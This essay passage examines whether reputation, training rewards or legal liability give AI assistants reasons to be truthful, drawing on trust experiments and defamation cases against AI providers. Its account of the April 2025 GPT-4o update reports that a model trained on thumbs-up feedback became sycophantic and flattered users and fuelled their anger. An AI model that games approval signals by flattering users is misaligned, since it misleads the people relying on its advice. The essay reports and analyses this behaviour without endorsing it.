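The customer can trust the pharmacist on a question that is new to him partly because he would lose business if he bluffed. This deters him only if she can recognise him again. If a different masked pharmacist served her each day, she could not connect a mistake to any one of them. She also has to remember the mistake, and it helps a great deal if she tells her neighbours. Finally, the pharmacist has to care about his future in the shop. A stand-in working his last day before he emigrates has little to fear from being identified, because the neighbours' complaints will never reach him.

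### When honesty pays

A simple repeated game shows how these conditions work together. Suppose the pharmacist can gain g by telling a customer something false, for instance that a useless product will help her. With probability q she finds out, and he then loses v in every later month because she and the people she warns shop elsewhere. He discounts the future by a factor d between 0 and 1, so a loss of v next month weighs on him today as d·v, the same loss a month later as d²·v, and so on. Added up, the losses come to

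d·v + d²·v + d³·v + … = d·v/(1 − d).

He suffers them only with probability q, so he does better to be honest when

g < q·d·v/(1 − d).

Let g = 10, v = 2, d = 0.9 and q = 0.6. The future losses are worth 0.9 × 2/0.1 = 18, and the expected loss is 0.6 of that, or 10.8. This is slightly more than the 10 he would gain by lying, so he does better to be honest. If q fell to 0.5, the expected loss would be 9 and he would do better to lie. The threshold is zero, and any gain makes the lie worthwhile, if d = 0 (as for the man about to emigrate), if nobody ever finds out (q = 0), or if losing customers costs him nothing (v = 0).

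Most wrong answers at a pharmacy counter are probably careless rather than dishonest, and reputation does less to prevent careless ones. Suppose skipping a check makes the pharmacist wrong one time in twenty. His expected loss from skipping it is then 10.8/20 = 0.54, so if reputation is all he cares about, he will look the interaction up only when the effort is a smaller loss to him than that.

### What errors cost human speakers

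People lose trust in speakers who make false statements, and they are slow to regain it. In *Why do so few people share fake news?* (2020), Altay, Hacquin and Mercier showed 1,040 Americans three or four news stories from a single source and asked how far they trusted it, on a seven-point scale. A source with three real stories followed by a fake one scored 0.98 points lower than a source with only the three real ones, whereas adding a real story after three fake ones raised the score by only 0.30. The drop was the same size whether the source was a media outlet or an acquaintance on Facebook. In a second experiment, with political news, a fake story lowered trust in the source by 0.95 points even when the story favoured the participant's own party.

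Altay and colleagues then asked other people how much they would have to be paid to share fake stories. On average, about two-thirds wanted at least $10, and people asked for more if the story would come from their own account than if an anonymous account would show it to the same contacts. Their contacts would see the falsehood either way, so this difference is the study's best evidence that fear for one's reputation holds people back. However, the payments were hypothetical. In the last experiment, an average of 57% also wanted money to share a true story, so some of the reluctance is unrelated to whether the story is true.

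The loss also depends on how confidently the speaker spoke. In *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, Vullioud and colleagues (2017) gave participants the same advice from a confident adviser and an unconfident one. Participants were more likely to follow the confident adviser, but after learning that the advice was bad, they trusted the unconfident one more. A confident adviser who proved wrong also lost more trust than one whom people had followed for his competence. Vullioud and colleagues explain this by treating confidence as a commitment in which the speaker accepts a larger loss if he is wrong, which gives hearers a reason to believe him.

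However, hearers also consider how good a speaker's evidence was. Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, found that confident speakers who turned out to be wrong recovered trust if they had had strong evidence, as when a witness mistakes a man for his identical twin. They also found that confident speakers lost trust if they had only been guessing, even when they turned out to be right.

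Concern for reputation can also work against the truth. *Fighting Fake News with Peer Feedback* (Asako, Kamijo and colleagues, 2026) analyses a game in which people decide whether to pass on news from sources that may be unreliable, and receivers respond with likes or negative comments. The theory predicts that people with bad sources will learn from this feedback to stop sharing. It also predicts that fake news will spread more if senders care about their reputation than if they care about accuracy. This isn't so surprising, because someone who wants others to think well of him has a reason to say what they will approve of, whether or not it is true.

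### Which entity would bear the reputation?

In all of these experiments, participants had an identifiable source they could trust less. But if a chat assistant replies "Yes, at the usual doses" and is wrong, the customer could blame the conversation, the version of the model, the named assistant or the provider.

The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we interact with a virtual entity bound to the memory of one conversation, rather than with the abstract model or the hardware. If he is right, the entity that answered the customer deals only with her and has no other customers to lose. She can reopen the conversation and complain, but warning her neighbour about the entity would be pointless, because the neighbour will start her own conversation and meet a different entity.

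Warning people about a version of a model makes more sense. One user's bad experience with it is evidence for the next user, and testers can count how often it is right. But users may not know which version they are talking to. OpenAI made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of the model called GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Users' praise or blame also does not affect the version itself.

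The name of an assistant such as ChatGPT outlasts any one version of it. Philosophers disagree about whether there is a lasting character behind such a name. Jonathan Birch thinks the character is a projection in the user's mind, partly because several models may take part in producing a single conversation. Keeling and Street (2026) dispute this. The disagreement may not matter much for reputation, because a name can have a reputation without a mind behind it, just as a restaurant can keep its good name through several changes of cook. But the name is then a poor guide to the current cook or model, and the owner suffers if the work is bad.

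*The Artificial Self*, an essay on how AI systems come to identify with one of these entities rather than another, argues that design choices already influence which one they identify with. Providers could presumably make assistants easier to recognise by giving them longer memories or giving individual agents identifiers. That would help hearers keep track of an assistant, but it wouldn't give the assistant a reason to care what they concluded.

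The provider is the only candidate that clearly meets all the conditions. It has a name, its customers talk to one another, and it wants to stay in business. People also seem willing to hold an organisation responsible for what it publishes, judging by the participants who marked down media outlets as heavily as acquaintances. But the provider didn't choose the sentence that the customer read.

### Nothing to lose, and perhaps nothing to gain

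In *Words Without Consequence*, an essay in The Atlantic, MIT professor Deb Roy (2026) argues that social sanctions, legal penalties and loss of reputation all presuppose "a continuous agent whose future can be made worse by what they say" (quoted in MIT News). With a language model there is no such agent, he says, so the stakes that normally hold speakers to their words don't apply.

A speaker could fail Roy's test by lacking continuity or by having nothing that could go badly for it. In the game, a speaker with no continuity has d = 0 and a speaker with no interests has v = 0, and the threshold is zero in both cases. If providers give assistants lasting memories and stable names, Roy's point about continuity will weaken, and he will have to rely on the claim that nothing can be bad for a model. Butlin and Viebahn rely on the same claim when they deny that users can sanction a chatbot.

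Even if Roy is right on both counts, it doesn't follow that a model will tend to say false things. When the threshold is zero, a speaker has a reason to lie only if they have something to gain from it. The man who is about to emigrate is dangerous because he still wants the customer's money. A thermometer has no reputation to protect either, but nobody suspects it of deliberately misreporting the temperature. So it also matters whether anything in the way a model is made corresponds to g.

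TsviBT's LessWrong essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (November 2025) argues from the reader's side, mainly against people who post a model's text as if they had written it. TsviBT wants people who make public claims to stake some reputation on them, so that others can credit them when they are right and discount them when they are wrong. Readers keep a separate record of a person's reliability for each subject, trusting one friend about mathematics and another about photographs, and they make allowances for a remark that begins "this is just a guess". They also want to trace claims to their origin. If Bob calls Alice a cheat and Carol calls her a liar, but both are relying on Eve, David should know this before he decides to shun Alice. Someone who posts a model's text and, when it proves false, says that he was only posting machine output is falsifying the record that readers use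 to judge him.

The complaint that nobody's reputation is at stake is fair against people who won't stand by the AI text they post. But someone who does stand by it stakes his own reputation, and one commenter compares this to hiring a ghostwriter. TsviBT replies that anyone who hasn't investigated the text doesn't know enough to post it, and that anyone who has could write something better. That is a reason to think less of the poster, which means he does have a reputation to lose. The complaint fits a private chat better, because no person there presents the reply as his own.

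It also matters whether the hearer can check the claim. Another commenter contrasts two posts. One gives a 2,000-digit number that anyone can easily verify as a counterexample to the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem in arithmetic. The other collects Vietnam veterans' accounts of abuses they saw. If the posts turned out to be a model's work, the commenter says, the number would keep its value but the accounts would be worthless. The customer's question lies somewhere in between, because a pharmacologist could check the reply without caring where it came from, but the customer can't.

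### Training rewards in place of reputation

Perhaps a model doesn't need a future to worry about, because training can reduce its false answers as worry reduces the pharmacist's. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers on reward signals such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like them. If false answers score badly, training makes them rarer, even if nothing is bad for the model.

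Training has one advantage over reputation. Where the right answer is known, an automatic check can catch nearly every error, so q is close to 1, whereas most of the pharmacist's mistakes are never discovered. But training shapes general tendencies before the customer asks her question. If the reply is wrong, nothing happens to the model, and her complaint can at best influence a later round of training.

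Training can also supply the missing g. When graders miss a falsehood or prefer to hear that they are right, training rewards false or flattering answers, as a dishonest sale rewards the pharmacist. When a user clicks thumbs-up seconds after reading a reply, d is close to 0, because she is rating her first impression of the answer, before she has taken either tablet.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

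On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. The updated model was markedly more sycophantic, pleasing users at the expense of good advice. Its responses flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

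The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In the terms of the game, the training discounted the future too heavily. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

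Before OpenAI released the update, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the standard test results looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update on the strength of the users' reactions and later wrote that "this was the wrong call". It promised to treat behaviour problems, including hallucination and deception, as reasons to block a launch even when user tests look good.

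This episode gives some support to the view that market pressure disciplines providers. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within four days and explained in some detail what had gone wrong. No professional body could correct every pharmacist in the country that fast. OpenAI doesn't say how far it was protecting its reputation, but that probably played some part. But users' approval was also the reason the company released the update.

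Those users were probably not unusual. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When forum readers had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted it more. In the study's 2025 preprint, their confidence in its competence was 8% higher, their belief in its integrity 9% higher, and their willingness to use it again for similar questions 13% higher.

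Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have had little incentive to reduce sycophancy. Wider awareness of it would not obviously help, since users already know that models flatter them, according to the senior author, Dan Jurafsky (quoted in Stanford, 2026). But the experiments dealt with personal quarrels, in which it is hard to prove anyone wrong. A customer might be less loyal if a flattering answer made her ill and she realised what had caused it.

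The pressure users put on OpenAI to keep GPT-4o also had little to do with accuracy. OpenAI withdrew the model in August 2025, when it released GPT-5, but brought it back after some paying users objected. OpenAI (2026) explains that they wanted more time to move their creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. When the company retired it for good in ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, yet more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save it, as Small (2026) reported in Entrepreneur. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), writing in Fortune, attributed the revolt partly to the colder personality of its replacement. These users were a small minority, and they weren't asking for the April update back. OpenAI was also under pressure to retire the model, partly from several wrongful-death suits that mentioned it.

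### Can a brand's reputation discipline a single claim?

Suppose an assistant answers a million questions about medicines each month and gets 2% of them wrong, giving 20,000 false answers. If one in a hundred of these comes to light, the provider is embarrassed 200 times a month, and halving the error rate would prevent 100 of those embarrassments. The provider has a reason to halve it if 100 embarrassments would cost more than the extra training and testing. But any one false answer has only a 1% chance of embarrassing the provider, whose customers also judge it by the poems and computer code its assistant writes. Nobody at the company ever decides whether that particular answer is worth the risk.

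A pharmacy chain also has a brand to protect, but if a customer complains, a manager can find out which pharmacist served her, and that pharmacist has his own reputation to lose. At a model provider, the pressure to protect the brand affects only the people who train and test the model. They can make a whole class of errors rarer once they know about it. But the company's tests missed sycophancy, even though it was easy to notice because it affected conversations on many subjects. A false reply about taking a herbal tea with a new medicine may mislead only a handful of people, none of whom can tell that it is false.

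A general assistant's reputation also combines subjects that TsviBT's careful reader would judge separately. The customer may think well of ChatGPT because it helped her with recipes and a letter to her landlord, but that is very little evidence that its answers about drug interactions are reliable. A pharmacy chain that puts its own name on an assistant has more to lose from bad answers about medicines, because its customers know it for medicines. If she has nothing else to go on, that is a modest reason to prefer the chain's assistant. She has some reason to think the chain tested it on common medicines, but much less reason to think anyone asked it about her herbal tea.

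## Who is legally liable when a model's false statement does harm?

A provider's concern for its reputation gives a customer no right to a remedy if the assistant misleads her, but the law might. If the pharmacist carelessly tells her "Yes, at the usual doses" and following that advice damages her kidneys, she knows whom to sue. If a chat assistant gives her the same answer, she first has to work out whom to sue, and then usually has to show that the defendant did something wrong.

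### What the law asks about a speaker's mind

People who make false statements mainly face four kinds of liability. The table gives the usual rules in simplified form, with the American rules for defamation and perjury.

| Liability | Who brings the case | What they must show about the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Defamation | The person the statement is about | At least carelessness. A public figure must show "actual malice", which means that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was |
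| Negligent misstatement | Someone who relied on the statement | The speaker owed that person a duty of care and was careless. Honesty is no defence |
| Professional malpractice | A client or patient | The speaker fell below the standard of a competent member of the profession |
| Perjury | The state | The speaker said something important under oath without believing it |

Defamation law protects the person a statement is about, not the person who hears it. The customer can't sue for defamation over a false statement about tablets, however ill she becomes. She has to rely on negligence or product liability law.

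A model fits all of these rules badly. Nobody can put it under oath or take away its licence, and whether it believes anything is disputed. The rule on carelessness seems to fit better, because we could compare the model's answer with a competent pharmacist's, but a model isn't a legal person and has no money to pay damages. So courts look at the provider, or at the deployer, the business that puts a model in front of its own customers. They can do this without settling whether machines can be responsible for anything. Holding either company liable is difficult because probably nobody there saw the false sentence, so nobody knew it was false or decided not to check it.

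Eugene Volokh, an American scholar of free-speech law, argues in *Large Libel Models? Liability for AI Output* (2023) that a company's staff can be at fault without having seen the false statement. If someone tells the company that its model keeps producing a particular falsehood about her and the company does nothing, it now knows about the falsehood, which could be enough for actual malice. A company can also be careless in designing its product, for instance by not checking whether the quotations its model attributes to newspapers exist. A private person harmed by an invented quotation might then sue for negligence.

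Section 230, a 1996 US statute, usually protects American websites from suits over what their users post. It covers information that someone else provided, but nobody else provided a sentence that the model made up. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?*, Volokh and Jane Bambauer say that the statute does not protect AI-generated content.

### Air Canada's chatbot

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight. The site's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days. Its reply linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt bought tickets and applied in time, but the airline refused to refund the difference.

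Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online. The airline argued that it could not be liable for information its agents or representatives gave, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or in a chatbot's reply. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt's reliance on the reply was reasonable because he had no reason to think one part of the website more accurate than another. The tribunal awarded him C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

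Philosophers who think that chatbots make proxy assertions on a company's behalf would expect this result. But the case was easy because Air Canada told the tribunal almost nothing about how the chatbot worked, so the tribunal didn't have to decide how much care would have been enough. Its decisions don't bind other courts, and it didn't say whether the chatbot ran on a large language model. Still, Moffatt is the only claimant discussed here who sued because he had believed a false answer, while the others sued over false statements about themselves.

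### When nobody at the company knew

In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a gun-rights foundation's lawsuit. ChatGPT wrote that the foundation was accusing Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling its money. The real lawsuit had nothing to do with Walters. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and in May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

Google later relied on this decision in a Delaware case, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. According to Adams (2026), Google read the Georgia court as asking whether a reasonable reader would have been misled in the circumstances, and whether the actual reader believed the statement. Riehl had seen OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong. ChatGPT had also told him that it couldn't open the link he gave it, and he had a copy of the real complaint. He soon established that the story was false and didn't publish it.

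The Georgia court also found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this output would probably be false. Walters pointed out that OpenAI knew its model sometimes made things up, but the court did not think this was enough, because it would put OpenAI at fault simply for offering ChatGPT. The court's reasoning seems right for actual malice, because knowing that 2% of answers are false isn't the same as knowing that this one is. It is less obviously right for negligence, since a car maker can be careless about brakes without knowing which car's brakes will fail. But a claimant must also show what the company should have done differently, and Walters did not.

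### What the company knew after a complaint

According to his legal complaint, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck posted publicly in December 2023 that Google's Bard chatbot was producing falsehoods about him, and exchanged emails with a Google employee who failed to help and resigned two months later. He posted again in February 2024, and wrote to Google's legal department in July and August 2025. He is suing Google over 22 later outputs, which include invented accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. Google does not contend that they are true. The ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says* reported a Google spokesperson's response that most of the allegations concerned Bard hallucinations the company had addressed in 2023, and that a creative user can get a chatbot to say something misleading.

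Google asked the Delaware court to dismiss the suit, and Adams refused on 24 July 2026. Both sides accepted, for that motion, that Starbuck is a public figure, so he will have to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence. When the defendant is an organisation, the plaintiff must show that the people in it who were responsible for the publication had that state of mind. Google objected that Starbuck had written to its lawyers rather than its engineers. Adams replied that managing such a product is a team effort, and that she couldn't yet rule out that the legal department was responsible for policing its outputs.

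Starbuck also alleges that Google's AI generated admissions that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and had been deliberately engineered to harm people Google's executives disagree with. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe a system he accuses of constant fabrication. Adams let both allegations stand because a Delaware claimant need only describe something possible, and she thought it possible that the AI had access to such facts and reported them correctly. That is very unlikely, because a model ordinarily has no record of other people's conversations or of its makers' motives. If the case reaches the exchange of evidence, Google's own records should be far better evidence than the model's output.

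So the ruling lets Starbuck look for evidence, but it doesn't mean he is likely to win. He had already sued Meta over similar falsehoods, and Meta settled in August 2025 and hired him as an adviser, according to *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*. At that time, no American court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot.

James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, is making a similar argument in Illinois. He says that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, reported that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. A federal judge let part of his suit go ahead in September 2026. In October he filed an amended complaint, alleging that Google privately apologised in 2025 and that false statements continued into September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes him as a limited public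 figure, so he too has to prove actual malice.

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar contractor that sued Google in March 2025, may have an easier task. Unlike Walters, it can point to lost business, and if the judges treat it as a private figure, it should need to show only negligence. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*, former customers told the firm that they had cancelled contracts after reading in Google search results that it had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general. No government had ever sued it. The Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models* notes the complaint's allegation that none of the pages Google cited reported such a suit. The case moved from state to federal court later in 2025.

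### German courts and the provider's own words

German claimants can ask a court to forbid a statement without proving that anyone was at fault. LG München I (2026), from a regional court in Munich, concerned a publishing house. When users typed its name, Google's search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". The AI Overview for that search began by affirming that the publisher was known for dubious practices, then listed the features of the supposed scam and advised readers what to do. It also connected the publisher to another company, though the publisher said the two were unrelated. None of the cited pages made that connection, and the first didn't mention the publisher at all.

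Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, as a search engine does. German courts require search engines to act only when someone reports an obvious violation, because search engines can't check every page and the internet would be unusable without them. The Munich court held that an AI Overview is different because it organises and evaluates material in its own words, Google alone controls the algorithms, and people can search well without it. Google could also have compared the Overview with the pages it cited. On 28 May 2026 the court issued an injunction covering most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

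The court gave another reason, which answers Löhr's worry about speech for which nobody is responsible. The publisher couldn't sue the owners of the cited pages, because they hadn't made the accusation. If Google were liable only for obvious violations, nobody would be liable for a false accusation that takes some work to disprove.

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary and the theory of liability unusual. But the court left open whether a duty to check arises only after a complaint, because the publisher had complained twice and a similar text still appeared eight days after the first complaint. The court's order was also an injunction, and unlike an injunction, damages normally require intent or negligence under German law. Google said it would appeal, as Connor reported for Deutsche Welle.

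Four days later, a court in Berlin refused to treat AI Overviews as Google's own commercial communication. The Overviews had named cheaper "scent twins" of a company's perfumes, and the company claimed Google was using its trademarks. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) argues that the Berlin court understood search engines better than the Munich court did, and warns that the Munich approach could push providers to remove too much. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) finds the two decisions compatible, which seems the better reading. The Overviews in the Berlin case stayed close to the search results, with a link for every statement, and the question under trademark law was whether Google was promoting its own goods. A Frankfurt court had already accepted in September 2025 that Google could be liable for a false Overview, though it found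 the Overview in that case accurate when read as a whole, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*.

If the Munich reasoning stands, it should apply at least as strongly to a chat assistant that answers without citing any pages, since the provider can't claim it was only summarising someone else.

### Disclaimers

Most assistants carry a warning that they can make mistakes. In the Illinois case, Google argued that because of such warnings, ordinary users would not believe that AI Overviews convey facts, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026). This argument is surprising, because people use the product to look up facts. The Munich court similarly thought the feature would lose much of its value if everyone regarded it as unreliable and checked every link.

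Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, compare providers' advertising with their warnings. Microsoft promised that Bing users would "get an actual answer", but also told them to double-check the facts before acting on that answer. Google offered a button for checking Gemini's replies and warned that the button could also make mistakes.

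A warning may show that a reader shouldn't have taken the statement as fact, and that the company wasn't reckless. It helped OpenAI on both points, but Riehl had much better reasons for doubt than a general notice. In the Delaware and Illinois cases, the judges wouldn't treat the warnings as decisive before anyone had established which users saw them. In Munich, the fact that users could check a statement did not excuse it, just as a newspaper is still liable for a false headline when the article inside corrects it. Volokh also doubts that a general disclaimer should protect a company, since a newspaper that printed "some of our stories may be false" on its front page would still be liable for libel.

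General warnings are also weak evidence for the hearer. If the same warning appears under a reply about aspirin and a reply about a medicine released last month, she can't use it to decide which reply to doubt.

### The new European product rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A court may presume the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove and she shows that it is likely. Companies can't use their terms and conditions to exclude this liability, though warnings may affect how much safety people are entitled to expect.

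The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, unless the owner uses the property or data only for work. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or damage to reputation, so it would not have helped Moffatt, who lost money on a fare, or Walters, Starbuck, Keene, Wolf River or the Munich publishers.

The directive covers harm like the damage to the customer's kidneys, but her claim may still fail because the directive's preamble says that information is not a product. The EU's highest court ruled similarly under the old directive in 2021, in a case about an Austrian newspaper that had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A provider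 could argue that a false answer about tablets is likewise bad advice. The customer could reply that the newspaper only printed a columnist's words, whereas the software generated this answer, so the defect is in the software. Her argument seems stronger, but no court has settled the question.

### Should there be a duty to tell the truth?

Wachter and colleagues worry more about "careless speech" than about dramatic fabrications. They use the term for confident answers with small errors, oversimplifications, misleading references or a hidden slant. One such answer may not do enough damage to sue over, but they think that many together could degrade science, education and public debate.

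"Do Large Language Models Have a Legal Duty to Tell the Truth?" finds few existing duties to tell the truth in EU law. Most are vague or apply only to particular professions, sectors or state institutions. The paper proposes a new legal duty on providers to minimise careless speech. Providers would have to align their models with a plural and representative range of reliable sources, through open and democratic processes.

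This proposal concerns how a company designs a model, which its designers can influence, and doesn't require anyone to have known about a particular sentence. But someone would have to decide what is true or representative. That is manageable for drug interactions but much harder for political questions, on which a regulator could punish unwelcome answers. The most promising precedent for the proposal, a 2013 German decision about Google's autocomplete suggestions, also imposes a weaker duty than the one proposed. As LG München I describes the decision, Google normally has to act only once it learns of a possible violation, and users can't report oversimplifications they haven't noticed.

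Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, opposes new laws for particular technologies. He argues that legislators can't foresee how a technology will develop, that large companies end up shaping the rules meant to restrain them, and that general principles such as those against fraud and negligence are already enough. The cases so far give him some support, since judges in three countries decided them under existing law. But existing law requires a claimant who can show harm, and careless speech seldom produces one. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much harm these small errors do in total, which a claimant suing over one of them doesn't have to measure.

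The US Congress is not close to requiring AI models to be truthful. Two bills from 2025 deal with liability for AI products but don't include such a requirement, and both lapse if Congress doesn't pass them by early January 2027. The AI LEAD Act would let people sue over defective AI products, which might include one that gives dangerous advice. The RISE Act would instead protect developers from suits over errors their products make when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use them, provided the developers publish certain technical information. The professionals would then be responsible for the result, as lawyers already are when they file citations that a model invented.

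### What a false answer costs the company

A company that thinks only of money will compare the cost of preventing a false answer with what that answer is likely to cost it in court:

expected legal cost = chance of a claim × chance that it succeeds × damages.

Moffatt's damages were C$650.88. If one in a hundred customers in his position made a claim, and 80% of those claims succeeded, the expected legal cost of misleading one customer would be 0.01 × 0.8 × C$650.88, or about C$5.21.

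Suppose the chatbot has a million conversations a year and misleads one customer in a thousand, each of whom loses as much as Moffatt did. The 1,000 customers lose C$650,880 in total, and the airline expects to pay about C$5,200 of it. If staff could check each conversation for 50 cents and catch every error, the checks would cost C$500,000. That is less than the customers would save, but almost a hundred times what the airline would save.

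The airline does have a reason to correct a known, recurring mistake. If rewriting the answer about bereavement fares costs C$800, the airline recovers that money once the correction has kept 154 customers from being misled. A disclaimer costs even less. If it cut claimants' chance of success from 80% to 40%, it would halve the airline's expected legal cost without making any answer more accurate.

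These figures leave out lawyers' fees and bad publicity, and the Moffatt case surely cost Air Canada more in both than C$812. Class actions and regulators can also make many small losses expensive for a provider. The amount at stake depends heavily on the claimant. Starbuck is asking for $15 million, so even a 5% chance of losing that amount is an expected loss of $750,000 for Google. Damages for a serious injury can also be large, but a customer who falls ill has to suspect the assistant's answer, still have a copy of it, and prove that it caused her illness. So the present law probably gives providers more reason to prevent falsehoods about well-known people who complain than mistakes about medicines that nobody traces back to the assistant.

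### What liability tells the hearer

A customer who knows that the provider could be liable can infer that it has some reason to fix reported errors. Like the provider's reputation, this makes a reply about two common medicines a little more credible, but it adds very little credibility to a reply about her herbal tea.

She can infer more from the pharmacist's liability than from the provider's, because he can respond to it by looking up the combination before he answers, whereas nobody at the provider can check the model's answer before she gets it.

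Her claim may also depend on how much she trusted the assistant. If she tells a court that she trusted it completely, the provider can point to its warning and argue that she shouldn't have. A pharmacy chain that put the assistant on its own website would find this harder to argue after *Moffatt*, at least in British Columbia. So her claim is somewhat stronger if she asks the chain's assistant, even if it runs on the same model and gives the same answer.

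## Can a model be sincere or insincere?

When a stranger gives you directions to the station, you believe him mainly because you assume he is honest. A sincere model could be a good source in the same way, even if it had nothing to lose. Sincerity means saying what you believe, and philosophers dispute whether a model believes anything, but researchers have found ways to test several related properties without settling that question.

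### Sincere, truthful, calibrated, open about reasons

People often confuse sincerity, or saying what one believes, with three other things. A truthful speaker says what is true. A calibrated speaker is right about 70% of the time when she says she is 70% sure, and similarly at other levels of confidence. And some speakers accurately report what led them to make a claim, so that their stated reasons match their actual ones. A speaker can have any one of the four without the other three:

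- Sincerity: a shop assistant tells every customer that a herbal remedy is certain to cure their cold. He believes it, but it doesn't work. He thinks the published trials convinced him, when it was really the charm of the sales rep.
- Truthfulness: suppose Lackey's creationist teacher says only true things about evolution and believes none of them. She calls each one "about 60% likely" and tells the class that the fossils persuaded her, though she is just following the textbook.
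- Calibration: a tipster names a horse for every race and gives it a 30% chance. Three in ten of them win, so most of his picks are wrong. He says he studies the horses, but he copies a rival's figures and privately thinks the races are fixed.
- Matching reasons: a salesman guarantees that a face cream removes wrinkles, and adds that he is only saying so because he is on commission. The cream is useless and he knows it, but the commission really is his reason.

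A hearer has a particular reason to care about sincerity. An ignorant pharmacist has nothing better to tell her, whereas an insincere one may know that two medicines are dangerous together and hide it. Suppose a pharmacist always calls a safe pair safe, and out of ignorance also calls 5% of dangerous pairs safe. His "yes" is then 1/0.05 = 20 times as likely if the pair is safe as if it is dangerous. But suppose that one time in ten he wants the sale and says yes whatever he knows. The chance that he says yes to a dangerous pair becomes

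0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145,

and the ratio falls to about 7. If he studied until he never made an honest mistake, it would rise only to 10, because studying does nothing about the lies.

### Does a model believe anything?

If a model has no beliefs, it can be neither sincere nor insincere. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues hold in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* that current models have no minds. They accept that "believes" and "knows" are natural and helpful words for describing what a model does, but warn that taking them too seriously leads to mistakes, as it has in the study of animals.

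*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines two general arguments for views of this kind. The first is based on models' failures. If a student passes her own tutor's arithmetic tests but does no better than chance on everyone else's, she has probably memorised the answers. Likewise, if a model gets a question right in one wording and wrong in another, perhaps it never believed the answer.

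They reply that an isolated failure can have causes other than a lack of beliefs. Models used to miscount the r's in "strawberry", but a model receives text in chunks, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so the mistake is more like poor eyesight than an inability to count. Similarly, many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, without noticing that it should be Noah, and we don't conclude that they have no beliefs about the Bible.

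This reply works only for isolated failures. If the assistant's answer changed whenever the customer swapped the order of her two medicines, it would be hard to say that the model believed either answer. So the argument seems most useful as a test to apply subject by subject, since a model might have something like a belief about aspirin but not about the customer's herbal tea.

The second argument is that training on human text explains why a model sounds as if it has beliefs, so we needn't suppose that it has any. Grzankowski and colleagues don't find this decisive, and think that such arguments tend to assume what they set out to prove. Years of lectures explain why the pharmacist says what he does about blood thinners, but he still believes it. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that we may attribute beliefs and desires to models by default, much as we do to animals, provided we understand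 those states in an undemanding way. They are much more cautious about attributing consciousness.

Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, argues that asking a model about its inner states tells us little, because a statement about oneself is evidence of an inner state only if it refers to the speaker and the state helped to cause it. She traced such statements through the training of two families of small open models, using about 90,000 continuations. Denials of consciousness were almost absent from the text the models first learned from, but common in the much smaller set of example dialogues that developers chose for later training. A denial therefore reflects what developers put in the dialogues, and Šekrst points out that the same is true of a trained affirmation. The exact pattern may differ in commercial assistants, which are far larger than the models she studied. But the same problem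 applies to a model's assurance that it is being honest, since training can produce that statement too.

### Is it all bullshit?

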